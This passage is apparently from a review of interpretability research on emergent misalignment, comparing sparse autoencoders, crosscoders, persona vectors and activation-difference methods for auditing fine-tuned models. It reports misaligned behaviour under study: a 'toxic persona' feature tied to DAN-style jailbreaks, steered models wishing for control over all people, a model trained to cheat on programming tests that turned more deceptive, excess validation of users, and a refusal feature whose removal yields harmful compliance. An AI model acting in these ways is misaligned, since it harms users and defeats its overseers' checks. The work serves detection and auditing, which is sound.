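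Those ten ranked between 10th and 573rd by increase in strength. Nine features that increased more than any of them did not make the final list, so a large change in strength is a poor guide to what drives the behaviour. The ranking reduced two million features to a number small enough for the team to test by steering, and the steering tests selected the final ten.

### What the toxic persona feature responds to

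Feature #10, which the researchers named the toxic persona feature, caused the most misalignment. In web text, it fires most strongly on quotations from morally dubious people, such as wartime airmen laughing about the houses they had fired at. In chat logs, it fires on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. Its peak strength distinguishes these persona jailbreaks from ordinary instructions with a score of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with a score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When the researchers steered GPT-4o with this feature, the model answered like a comically evil character. For example, its response to an offer of one wish was a request for "unlimited control over the lives of all people".

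"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" proposes that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, including bad ones. A character who gives bad advice makes the answers in the fine-tuning data more likely, so strengthening that character lowers the training loss. The same character also behaves badly on other subjects, so the model becomes broadly misaligned.

A test on the original GPT-4o supports this. Steering with the toxic persona feature, with no other change, lowered the loss on all the wrong-advice datasets and raised it on almost all the correct ones. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains that steering can imitate training here because fine-tuning can in effect add a constant vector to a model's activations. If that vector points along an existing persona direction, the result is the same as steering.

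The written reasoning of some models also hinted at a persona. When the team used reinforcement learning to reward versions of o3-mini for wrong answers, some wrote that they were playing a "bad boy" persona. Others named AntiGPT or DAN, characters from well-known jailbreaks. Someone who read this reasoning could have guessed without an SAE that a persona was involved, but would not have gotten from it a direction to test in GPT-4o.

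The other features are better evidence of discovery. Several concerned sarcasm, including #89, which fires on long passages of sarcastically bad advice, and #55, which fires on sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. An investigator trying to explain malicious answers would probably think of evil or toxicity unprompted, but not of sarcasm. Feature #55 was stronger in models trained on obviously wrong advice than in models trained on subtly wrong advice, and the first group also gave more satirical or absurd answers. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from one training run per dataset.

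### Detecting and reversing the misalignment

Across the synthetic code and advice datasets, the increase in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones. Averaging over a single question was enough to classify a model accurately. But this is not an independent test, because the researchers chose the feature partly because its activation increased in nine of these misaligned models.

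Other experiments better show the feature's value as a warning. When the team mixed correct and incorrect training data, the feature was substantially stronger at 5% incorrect data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature also became stronger in a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on programming tests. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation but behaved more deceptively in other tests.

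The persona feature stayed weak in some versions of GPT-4o that gave misaligned answers after fine-tuning on human-written data. These models were also often incoherent, whether their training data was good or bad, and the researchers think their misaligned answers had a different cause.

Further training quickly reversed the misalignment. Training the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. The paper gives the total as 120 samples in the text and 200 in a summary table, although 35 × 4 is 140. Training on correct health advice for the same number of steps lowered the score to 0.5%. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, and its toxic persona feature did not return to the original level.

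Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, urge caution about such fast reversals. They saw misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B drop sharply after 40 examples of good financial advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid reversal largely disappeared. If OpenAI's datasets also differed in superficial ways, that may partly explain why so few samples were enough to reverse the misalignment.

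### Searching without knowing the behaviour

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easier task than an audit. They already knew the behaviour, had questions that elicited it, and could compare the model before and after a brief fine-tune. Longer training might create concepts that the original SAE lacks, and they suggest using crosscoders in that case.

They tried to remove one of these advantages by ranking features on 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead of the 44 questions. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm features ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. Two of the ten features fell outside the top 1,000. An auditor who read the passages for the top 100 features would have seen the four most important ones, and would have had good reason, from the words "toxic" and "sarcastic", to question the model about something other than cars.

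The auditor would still have to notice those four among 96 other features. The main study identified them by steering, but it relied on a grader already set up to recognize misalignment. The researchers did not test whether someone without the grader would have chosen the right features.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on how much the labels help. They repeated the search on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In each domain, most of the 200 features that had increased the most had no obvious connection to misalignment. The researchers picked about 30 features per model, mainly by label, and 20% of these caused misalignment when steered. Steering with the strongest, a feature for harmful jailbreak personas in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared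 with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

On three of the models, the team also steered with 50 random features from the same top-200 lists. This produced average misalignment rates of 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features chosen by label. A feature's position in the ranking did not predict its effect. The labels were therefore informative, but the team knew from earlier studies to look for jailbreaks, manipulation and sarcasm. A blind auditor with the same labels would not have had that knowledge.

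### Attributing bad answers to features

OpenAI's next method tried to choose better candidate features. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) notes that ranking features by activation change may miss the most important ones, because the features that change most need not cause the behaviour. That ranking also requires two closely related models, while the new method needs only one model that gives both good and bad answers to the same prompt.

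For each feature, the method estimates how much harder it would be for the model to produce an answer if the feature stayed at its average level. Measuring this directly would mean running the model again for each of about two million features, so the researchers approximate it at each token of the prompt:

δ = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Here a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The gradient g is how fast the loss on the answer changes as the activation changes. A low loss means the model assigns the answer a high probability.

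Suppose moving one unit along d lowers the loss on a bad answer by 0.2, so g·d = −0.2, and the activation is 4 units above average along d. Then δ = 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and removing the feature should raise the loss by about 0.8. For a good answer to the same prompt, g·d might be 0.1, which gives δ = −0.4. The difference, 1.2, measures how much more the feature promotes the bad answer than the good one. A feature 10 units above average would score zero if it had no effect on either answer, although a ranking by activation might put it near the top. The approximation is inaccurate when the gradient changes a lot between the average and the actual activation, so the researchers still checked their candidates by steering.

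They tested the method on a model trained to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. The 100 features with the largest attribution differences included more that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than the 100 with the largest activation changes, and their average effect was larger. The same was true, using 148 pairs, for a second model that sometimes inappropriately validated users' beliefs.

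The same feature ranked first in both cases. It also had the strongest steering effect, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. GPT-5 described its top passages as long political arguments, but steering with it produced provocative and often violent rhetoric. An auditor who saw only a label about politics could easily have overlooked it. The researchers were surprised that one feature could drive both malice and excessive agreement, and they would have been unlikely to propose that hypothesis in advance. They do not report whether the older ranking had missed this feature, so the result shows that attribution gives a better list but doesn't show that attribution was needed to find this feature.

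Looking only at features that had increased led to a clearer omission. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, also from December 2025, examined the 1,000 features that had decreased most after training on bad advice. The feature that decreased most, which the researchers called the assistant persona feature, fires on instructional web text and at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model, and no other feature in that group re-aligned the models as strongly. Many of the features that were best at re-aligning a model did little to misalign the original GPT-4o, which suggests that they protect against misalignment but that losing them is not enough to cause it.

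### Finding a direction without an SAE

The attribution formula needs a direction d but does not require that it come from an SAE. Soligo, Turner and co-authors (2025) found one by simple subtraction. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, use the same kind of calculation on N pairs of answers:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ (average activation on bad answer i − average activation on good answer i)

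Wang and colleagues report that, in the earlier work, adding the direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. Haseeb and Tahir needed only 50 pairs of answers to find their directions, whereas OpenAI's SAE was trained on 136 billion tokens. They also used their directions to trace the misalignment to particular attention heads, which move information between tokens. In three misaligned versions of a small Qwen model, replacing the outputs of five heads with those from the original model reduced misalignment from 39–51% to 11–23%.

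Persona vectors, introduced by Chen and co-authors in 2025, use the same subtraction but start from a named trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a description of the trait in ordinary language is enough to extract a vector automatically. The model answers questions with instructions to show the trait and with instructions not to, and researchers subtract the average activation for one set of answers from the average for the other. Chen and co-authors did this for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and found that the vectors could be used to predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning causes.

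| Method | What researchers need first | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, ranked by activation change | The model before and after fine-tuning, and a grader for the steering tests | Many separate directions, with passages that show what each responds to |
| SAE, ranked by attribution | One model, with good and bad answers to the same prompts | The same, chosen by their estimated effect on the answers |
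| Mean difference | One model, with good and bad answers | One direction without a description |
| Persona vector | A description of the trait | One direction for that trait |

Attribution and the mean difference start from nearly the same information. Both require someone to have noticed the bad behaviour and sorted the answers, so neither method discovers it. Persona vectors need no bad answers from the suspect model, but someone has to think of the trait. A long enough list of traits would reduce this problem. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses 53, including "evil" and "sarcastic". An auditor who measured how far a fine-tuned model had moved along each trait might well have found the main elements of OpenAI's explanation. The feature for provocative political writing would be harder to anticipate.

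Directions found without an SAE can also help prevent emergent misalignment. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B on the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the differences in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf built a small set of directions from these differences. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. However, removing the speaker directions also removed the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach.

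An SAE may allow a more selective intervention. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) identified features by a procedure similar to OpenAI's and added a penalty during fine-tuning for strengthening them in the harmful direction. This reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six domains, while performance on the narrow task fell by only about 4%. The paper reports a better trade-off than several alternatives, including steering during training. With prolonged training, however, the misalignment returned, apparently through other features or layers.

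An activation oracle comes closer to an open-ended search because it can describe a change that nobody has named. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), an agent used one to interpret the differences in activations between original and fine-tuned models, and did about as well as with an existing method that also uses no SAE. But most of the fine-tuned models showed little emergent misalignment because their training data included ordinary chat, so the experiment mainly tested whether the agent could recognise the narrow training.

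### Where the direction came from

The SAE mainly helped by showing, in readable terms, where the direction came from. A mean difference separates bad answers from good ones, but Haseeb and Tahir caution that it may also encode differences in content or style. OpenAI's SAE was trained on the base model, so the researchers could see that GPT-4o represented toxic and sarcastic characters before it was fine-tuned on bad advice. The SAE also divided the change from fine-tuning into several features with different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors.

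Researchers could get part of this account without an SAE by reading the passages whose activations point most strongly along a mean-difference direction. The result might be harder to interpret, because one direction could mix toxicity, sarcasm and the subject of the advice. Wang and colleagues write that they made progress "more quickly" with SAEs than with simpler methods, but they give no measurements. The mean difference may also vary between kinds of misalignment. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) studied a related effect and found a different direction for each domain, with no single direction for evil.

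*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) investigates the origin of a direction differently, by following persona vectors through pretraining. The vectors change most in the early stages, when the evil vector comes to express more sadism. This shows when a trait develops but not which text is responsible.

Vetter and colleagues looked for that text by searching a million web documents for those that most strongly activated 23 SAE features known to cause misalignment. The top results included descriptions of villains, accounts of domination, and mocking or cynical opinion pieces. They then tested whether more of this writing would bring out the bad personas it might have taught the models. Fine-tuning on the human-written documents, reformatted as answers to prompts, did not cause coherent misalignment in any of the three models they tested.

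The result changed when GPT-4o mini wrote new questions and answers based on the documents. Gemma 3 27B then gave misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% when they were based on random documents. The subject matter contributed to the effect, but so did the question-and-answer format or the wording of machine-written text. The models' developers have not released their pretraining data, so the researchers had to use a public collection of web pages. The idea that villains in web text gave rise to these features therefore remains plausible but unproven.

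## Narrow fine-tunes and unrelated models: crosscoders rebuilt to isolate differences

OpenAI's researchers found the persona features because they already had questions that brought out the bad behaviour. A crosscoder should be able to list the differences between two models without such questions. But when researchers used BatchTopK crosscoders to compare Gemma's chat model with a medical version, they found no new features. Two 2026 papers redesign the crosscoder to leave more room for differences. *Delta-Crosscoder* addresses small changes from narrow fine-tuning, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* addresses models from different developers.

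### Why an ordinary crosscoder misses small changes

A BatchTopK crosscoder's bias towards shared features is strongest when fine-tuning has changed little. Suppose a shared concept contributes 2 units to each model's activation. Representing it removes a squared error of 4 from each model, or 8 in total. If fine-tuning adds 0.5 units of a new concept to one model, representing that concept removes only 0.25. On a token where both occur, representing the shared concept reduces the error 32 times as much, and the shared concept probably occurs on far more tokens. The crosscoder therefore rarely learns a feature for the new concept, even if that concept determines whether the model gives dangerous advice.

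Jiralerspong and Bricken saw this bias directly when they trained crosscoders on artificial data. In all three designs they tried, features for concepts unique to one model appeared later in training than features for shared concepts.

### The Delta-Crosscoder

In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem and colleagues reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and leave the other 80% for differences. The shared features get a larger quota of active slots, so common concepts don't need to compete for the rest. The researchers also add a term to the loss:

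L_Δ = ‖(y − x) − Σⱼ fⱼ(vⱼ − uⱼ)‖²

Here x and y are the activations of the original and fine-tuned models, fⱼ is the strength of feature j, and uⱼ and vⱼ are its directions in the two models. The sum leaves out the shared features, so they cannot lower this term. In the example above, the shared concept cancels out in y − x, and only the 0.5 units of the new concept remain. A difference SAE uses the same subtraction, but the Delta-Crosscoder also reconstructs both models' activations. The new term has a weight of only 0.005 in the total loss because larger weights made the reconstructions worse.

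The training text also changes. The researchers have the original model answer half of 200,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half. They then run both models on all the prompts and answers. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely to contain traces of what it learned, which gives features that represent the change more chances to fire. This text makes up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The rest comes from web pages, chat logs and, by default, the fine-tuning data.

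An auditor may not have the fine-tuning data, and in the concealed-objective game an SAE helped only when its training text included the planted documents. Kassem and colleagues therefore left out the fine-tuning data in two settings, one with emergent misalignment and one with a false fact. They report that the recovered features behaved as before. This is encouraging, but they did not repeat the check on the other kinds of model.

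### Ten models with planted changes

The researchers tested the method on ten model organisms. Six were Llama and Qwen models with emergent misalignment, fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Two had learned false facts from invented documents, such as that professional bakers heat the oven to 450°F. Another played a guessing game, giving hints about the word "gold" without revealing it. The last had developed a preference for cats from training on number sequences that never mention cats, an effect known as subliminal learning.

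For each model, the researchers took the three non-shared features with the highest relative norms (the length of a feature's direction in the fine-tuned model compared with the original). They steered the model with each feature while asking it open questions such as "What's on your mind?", and read the passages on which the feature fired most strongly. They found a relevant feature in each of the ten models.

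Steering had clear effects with some features and weaker effects with others. The baking feature made the fine-tuned model bring up oven temperatures unprompted and made the original model endorse the 450°F claim it normally rejects. Steering the guessing-game model produced riddles but not the secret word, which appeared only in the feature's top passages. The cat feature had little consistent effect on general conversation, although its top passages contained cat words and number patterns like those in the training data.

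The least expected result came from the misaligned models, each of which had one feature that controlled misalignment and another that controlled refusal. Adding the refusal feature made the models refuse harmless questions, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful requests. Someone investigating bad financial advice might not think to check whether the model's refusals had changed too. But the researchers would need to compare refusal rates without steering to establish that fine-tuning had changed how often the models refuse.

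The older crosscoders did worse. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' crosscoder, which designates some features as shared, succeeded on six of the ten models. A BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active features succeeded on four. For a version with 200, the paper reports five successes in one place and four in another.

These totals make the advantage look broader than it is. All the designs succeeded on the three misaligned Qwen models, and all the older ones failed on the three misaligned Llama models, so three of the Delta-Crosscoder's four extra successes over the designated-shared-feature design come from similar fine-tunes of a single base model. The researchers also do not report results with only the new loss term or only the new training text, so it is unclear which matters more.

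To check for false alarms, a Delta-Crosscoder was trained on two identical copies of Llama. All the non-shared features had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked exclusive to either copy. This is an easy test because identical models have identical activations. Testing two versions that differ in some harmless way would better show how often the top three features are false leads.

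The relative norms may also be less extreme than expected from a method meant to isolate differences. In one run without fine-tuning data, the highest value was 52.5, presumably a percentage. If so, that feature's direction was only about 11% longer in the fine-tuned model, and it would have counted as shared under the cut-offs used for Gemma's chat model. The Delta-Crosscoder can apparently rank the right feature first without making it exclusive to one model.

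### Reading the average difference instead

A much simpler method had already worked on the same four kinds of model organism. The team that had compared Gemma's base and chat models describes it in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025). They run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and record the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens. At each position p, they average the difference over all the passages:

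dₚ = average of (yₚ − xₚ)

The passages are unrelated to the fine-tuning and have little in common with one another, so whatever remains after averaging is something the fine-tuned model adds to its activations regardless of the text.

The team interprets dₚ in two main ways. The first, Patchscope, uses a prompt of repeated words, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and inserts a scaled copy of dₚ at the last position. The model continues the pattern by predicting words related to the inserted vector. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the top predictions included "stocks" and "investments". The second is to steer the fine-tuned model by adding dₚ at every token while it answers ordinary requests. When the team asked the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included "a cozy cat coffee". They call the whole procedure the Activation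 Difference Lens (ADL).

To test whether an auditor could use the ADL results, they gave them to a GPT-5 agent and asked it what each of 33 model organisms had learned, with no hints about the subject. Other agents instead got ordinary answers to the same 20 requests. In some conditions, the agents could also send a limited number of their own prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. A second language model graded each report from 1 to 5. For most model organisms, a 2 meant roughly that the agent had found the general subject, and a 4 or 5 required more specific details.

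| What the agent received | Prompts it could send | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The ADL also reduced the need for a capable agent. In a single run with a weaker version of GPT-5, agents with ADL results and five prompts identified at least the general subject for 97% of the models, while agents with 50 prompts and no ADL results did so for 12%. In AuditBench, by contrast, agents often failed to use what their tools revealed.

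The 39% may understate what a search without activations can achieve, because the agents could send only single questions and did not have scaffolded user sampling, which did well on AuditBench's similarly trained models.

Kassem and colleagues compared the Delta-Crosscoder with the ADL by asking GPT-5.2 to infer what the fine-tuning had been about from a feature's five top passages and two steered answers. GPT-5.2 was told nothing about the subject. The two methods scored about equally on emergent misalignment and false facts, and both scored perfectly on the guessing game. The ADL did better on the cat-loving model. The researchers did not rerun the ADL, but used its best published result for each task.

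This was the closest the researchers came to testing discovery, because they did not give GPT-5.2 the answer. But they gave it only features they had already identified as relevant. If the top passages came from a corpus that included the fine-tuning data, its input may also have contained some of that data.

The researchers argue that the Delta-Crosscoder needs less analysis because it does not need an agent to question the model. But agents given ADL results found the general subject for 82% of the models without asking any questions. ADL also needs only the averages from the first five tokens of each passage and no dictionary, whereas a Delta-Crosscoder must be trained for each pair of models.

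### Why these model organisms may be too easy

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting, and they do not present the ADL's success as good news for auditing. Every document in a narrow dataset concerns the same subject, so a model can lower its training loss by keeping that subject active even where it is irrelevant.

They tested this by removing the trace. In the fine-tuned model, they replaced the part of each activation along dₚ with the corresponding part from the original model. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models. On ordinary web text, predictions improved in two of the models, as expected if the trace came from overfitting. In the third, a small Gemma model, predictions on web text got slightly worse, but replacing parts of the activation along other directions did similar damage.

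Diluting the training data with one ordinary document for every ten invented ones also made the traces much harder to read. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Dilution can also weaken the planted belief itself, though this happened mainly in a small Llama model. In models with emergent misalignment, adding ordinary conversations weakened the traces but left most of the misalignment in place. This suggests that a model can keep a harmful behaviour while becoming harder to audit in this way.

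The traces are also far stronger than those of ordinary chat training. When the team compared three base models with their chat versions, they found little or nothing that the ADL could read. Agents comparing base models with chat models that had then been fine-tuned on a false fact did about as well as agents comparing the chat models before and after that fine-tuning. The narrow fine-tuning had masked everything else the chat models had learned. The researchers warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistic stand-ins for real training, and they recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while preserving the planted behaviour.

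The warning also applies to the Delta-Crosscoder, because its evaluation used ten models from the same four families and included no diluted versions. The perfect score shows that it can find changes that leave strong traces, and older crosscoders sometimes miss even these.

A crosscoder could still have an advantage when a change depends on context. If a concept appears on one token in a thousand, averaging over all tokens shrinks it a thousandfold, while a feature for it could fire at full strength on that token. An average also merges all the changes at a position into a single direction, whereas the Delta-Crosscoder separated refusal from misalignment. None of the ten models had a behaviour that depended on a rare trigger, so nobody has yet tested the first advantage.

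### Models with different architectures

Subtracting one model's activations from another's works only when their dimensions correspond, as they usually do for a model and its fine-tuned version. Unrelated models may have activations of different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the individual dimensions are not comparable. A crosscoder avoids this problem by giving each feature a separate direction in each model.

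In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken use this property to compare models from different developers. They first had to match the models' tokens, because "1989" may be a single token in one model and two tokens, "198" and "9", in another. Their procedure finds stretches of tokens that spell the same text in both models and takes the activations at the end of each stretch. It aligned more than 99% of 1,000 sample texts.

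Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary into features for model A only, features for model B only and shared features. If A, B and S stand for these groups, the reconstructions are:

x̂ = sum of fⱼuⱼ over the features in A and S

ŷ = sum of fⱼvⱼ over the features in B and S

The loss adds the two reconstruction errors and a small extra term that revives features that have stopped firing:

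L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + αL_aux

A feature in group A has no direction in model B, so it gets no training signal from model B's reconstruction error, and nothing pushes it to become shared. The main experiments used 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model and 90% shared.

The design therefore fixes the relative norm of each exclusive feature at exactly 0 or 1, so these values are no longer evidence that only one model uses a concept. A concept that both models have can still take up one feature in each exclusive group, much like the split features in the Gemma crosscoder. The researchers needed another way to check whether the exclusive features reflected real differences.

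### More recall and more false positives

They began with artificial data, for which they knew the correct answer. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions in a 256-dimensional space and made 51 exclusive to each model. To imitate a difference in architecture, they applied a random transformation to the second model's concepts. They counted a concept as recovered if a feature's direction matched it with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

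The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either an ordinary crosscoder or the designated-shared-feature design. Its advantage was greatest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, which is probably usual for real models. It also generally produced more false positives, some of which were features for shared concepts placed in an exclusive group, while others matched no concept.

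Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this trade-off worthwhile for safety work, because missing a dangerous difference is worse than investigating a false lead. That is reasonable when leads are few and easy to test, but in their comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the exclusive groups contained more than 9,000 features that were active and had reliable labels. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 which of these might be related to harmful behaviour, and it flagged 602. Most concerned violence, sexual content or hacking, but similar features often appeared in both models' exclusive groups, and both models refused requests on these topics in similar ways.

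For real models, the researchers created an exclusivity score. They train a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, independently of the crosscoder, and use it to translate a feature's direction. They then steer the first model with the original direction and the second with the translation. Claude Opus 4.1 rates the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so a feature scores 5 if the translated direction has a completely different effect.

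More of the DFC's exclusive features scored 5 than the most exclusive features of an ordinary crosscoder, while shared features scored about the same in both designs. This supports the new design, but a high score is only weak evidence about how the models behave. One Llama feature with the top score concerned floating islands. Steering Llama with it produced descriptions of island resorts, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat "The user is the user". Qwen can presumably write about floating islands too. Other features with perfect scores concerned hiking trails, leap years and dowries. A high score means that a linear map did not carry over a direction's effect, which can happen even when both models can write about the concept. The researchers say that exclusivity applies to a representation and not to what a model understands.

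### Political features and copyright refusals

The feature most clearly linked to behaviour was exclusive to Qwen and concerned alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. When the researchers asked about the Tiananmen Square protests, Qwen refused to answer. Adding the feature produced something like propaganda, and subtracting it led to a more truthful answer. In Llama, a feature for American exceptionalism turned a balanced answer about the United States into a claim of American superiority. Across 30 prompts for each feature, steering had a strong effect on the model that had the feature and almost none on the other.

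The DFC also found narrower Qwen features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's lending to developing countries. An ordinary crosscoder found only one broad feature for authoritarian governments and repression, with China among its main examples. The results varied between DFC training runs, which differed in the size of the exclusive groups or in their random starting point:

| Subject of the feature | Ordinary crosscoder, one run | DFC, five runs |
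|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | Found, in a broad form | Found in 5 |
| American exceptionalism | Not found | Found in 4 |
| China's lending to developing countries | Not found | Found in 3 |
| Hong Kong's status | Not found | Found in 2 |
| Taiwan's status | Not found | Found in 2 |

An auditor who trained only one DFC could therefore miss most of these features. The ordinary crosscoder had only one run, so some of its failures may be bad luck. Its broad feature ranked 1,898th by relative norm, which is low for a list that someone reads from the top, but within the 6,553 features that the largest DFCs reserve for each model.

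A second comparison used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3 8B. The DeepSeek model had a similar feature for Communist Party alignment, but this is a weak replication because the model is derived from Qwen. GPT-OSS had a feature that controlled copyright refusals. Adding it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Subtracting it stopped the model from refusing requests for copyrighted text, but the model mostly invented the text it produced.

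### Would direct questions have been enough?

Jiralerspong and Bricken say they expected the political features because Rager and co-authors had earlier used an automated crawler to find topics that language models avoid. The prompt asking Claude to flag interesting features also listed censorship as something to look for. Finding the Communist Party feature was therefore a successful test of the method, but not a discovery. Asking Qwen directly would also have revealed the difference, since it refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square even without steering.

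It is less clear that American exceptionalism is a difference in behaviour. Llama's normal answer in the main example was balanced, and the claims of superiority appeared only with steering. To show that Llama makes such claims more often than Qwen in ordinary use, the researchers would need to compare the two models' unsteered answers. If those answers were similar, direct questioning would find no difference, and for most purposes that would be the right result.

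Copyright refusal is the best candidate for a discovery. The researchers did not know about this difference beforehand, and they confirmed it by steering on 30 requests for copyrighted text and 30 harmless questions. Direct questioning would probably have revealed it too, if someone had thought to ask for song lyrics or a passage from a novel. An auditor who hadn't thought of this could send both models a large, varied set of ordinary requests and look for any that only one refuses.

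The paper compares the DFC with other crosscoders but not with a search of this kind, so it does not show whether the crosscoder was needed. Such a search would have been feasible, since the researchers sent Claude about 500,000 queries per pair of models to label and check features. With that many queries, Claude could have compared the two models' answers to several hundred thousand prompts.

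## Finding patterns in datasets and model outputs

SAEs can also help researchers analyze text, for example to compare two models' answers to several hundred thousand prompts. Researchers pass the text through a reader model, which doesn't have to be the model that wrote it, and record which of the reader's SAE features fire. Each feature that fires serves as a label on the text. Researchers can then compare how often the labels appear in different datasets, or relate them to an outcome such as clicks on a headline. The method works on text written by people and on answers from commercial models whose weights are private.

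The experiments on random language models raised the concern that a feature may reflect a pattern in text that the model never uses. This matters less to someone studying a dataset than to someone auditing a model's internals, because the goal is to find patterns in the text itself. When the texts are a model's answers, though, this kind of search can find only what the answers show, because it doesn't examine the activations of the model that wrote them.

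### HypotheSAEs

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a method for datasets in which every text has a known outcome, such as restaurant reviews with star ratings. The method starts from text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers (1,536 here) that a pretrained model computes for a whole text, so that similar texts get similar lists. The researchers train a TopK SAE on the dataset's own embeddings. The dictionary can be small because it only has to cover one kind of text. They used 1,024 features for restaurant reviews and 4,096 for speeches in Congress.

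The second step selects features that predict the outcome. If zᵢ lists the strengths of the M features on text i, and yᵢ is that text's outcome, the method finds the weights w that minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − zᵢ·w)² + λ(|w₁| + … + |w_M|)

The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero. The researchers adjust λ until the desired number of features, usually 20, have nonzero weights. For yes-or-no outcomes, they use logistic regression with the same penalty.

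In the third step, GPT-4o writes three candidate descriptions of each selected feature, using ten strong and ten weak examples for each description. GPT-4o mini checks each description against 200 texts, and the researchers keep the description that best matches the feature.

In the final test, which does not use the SAE, GPT-4o mini marks which held-out texts (texts not used in the earlier steps) contain each of the 20 concepts. A regression on all 20 then shows which ones predict the outcome. Because there are 20 chances of a lucky result, a concept passes only if its p-value is below 0.05/20, or 0.0025. Putting all the concepts in one regression also penalises a method that proposes the same idea several times.

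### From a feature to its description

HypotheSAEs selects features, but what it tests are descriptions, so a predictive feature is useful only if its description is predictive too. Movva and colleagues prove a bound on how much can be lost between the two. Let Z be 1 when the feature fires and 0 otherwise, let Ẑ be 1 when the text contains the described concept, and let the outcome Y lie between 0 and 1. The separation score measures how far the average outcome differs between texts with and without the feature:

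S(Z) = |E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]|

S(Ẑ) is the same quantity for the described concept. The bound is

|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ ε

ε = (1 − min(recall, precision)) / min(Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0])

Precision is the share of texts containing the concept that activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts that activate the feature that also contain the concept. If a feature is close to the outcome and a description is close to the feature, the description cannot be far from the outcome, which the researchers call a triangle inequality.

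For example, suppose an outcome occurs for 60% of the texts on which a feature fires and 30% of the rest, so S(Z) is 0.30. The feature and the concept each cover 10% of all texts, and precision and recall are both 0.9. Replacing a tenth of the texts in the smaller group changes its average by at most 0.1. The other group is nine times as large, so its average changes by at most about 0.01. The sum of these bounds is ε = 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11, so the described concept must have a separation score of at least 0.30 − 0.11 = 0.19.

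Descriptions are often too inaccurate for this guarantee to help. On the restaurant reviews, the best of ten descriptions had a median F1 score of 0.79. F1 combines precision and recall and is never lower than the smaller of the two, so if descriptions of headlines were equally accurate, ε would be at least 0.21. But only one of the 15 headline concepts that passed the final test had a separation score above 0.16. The inequality gives a reason to look for predictive features first and describe them afterwards, but only testing a description on held-out texts shows whether it works.

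A poor description can also hide a real finding. When GPT-4o described one feature as "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds", the concept explained 10% of the variance in restaurant ratings. Another description of the same feature, about restaurants responding to complaints in general, explained 0.3% and was not significant.

### Gains over other methods

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three alternatives. BERTopic groups texts by the similarity of their embeddings. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe the network's units. HypoGeniC gives a language model examples with their outcomes and asks it for hypotheses. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset, and the table shows how many passed the test.

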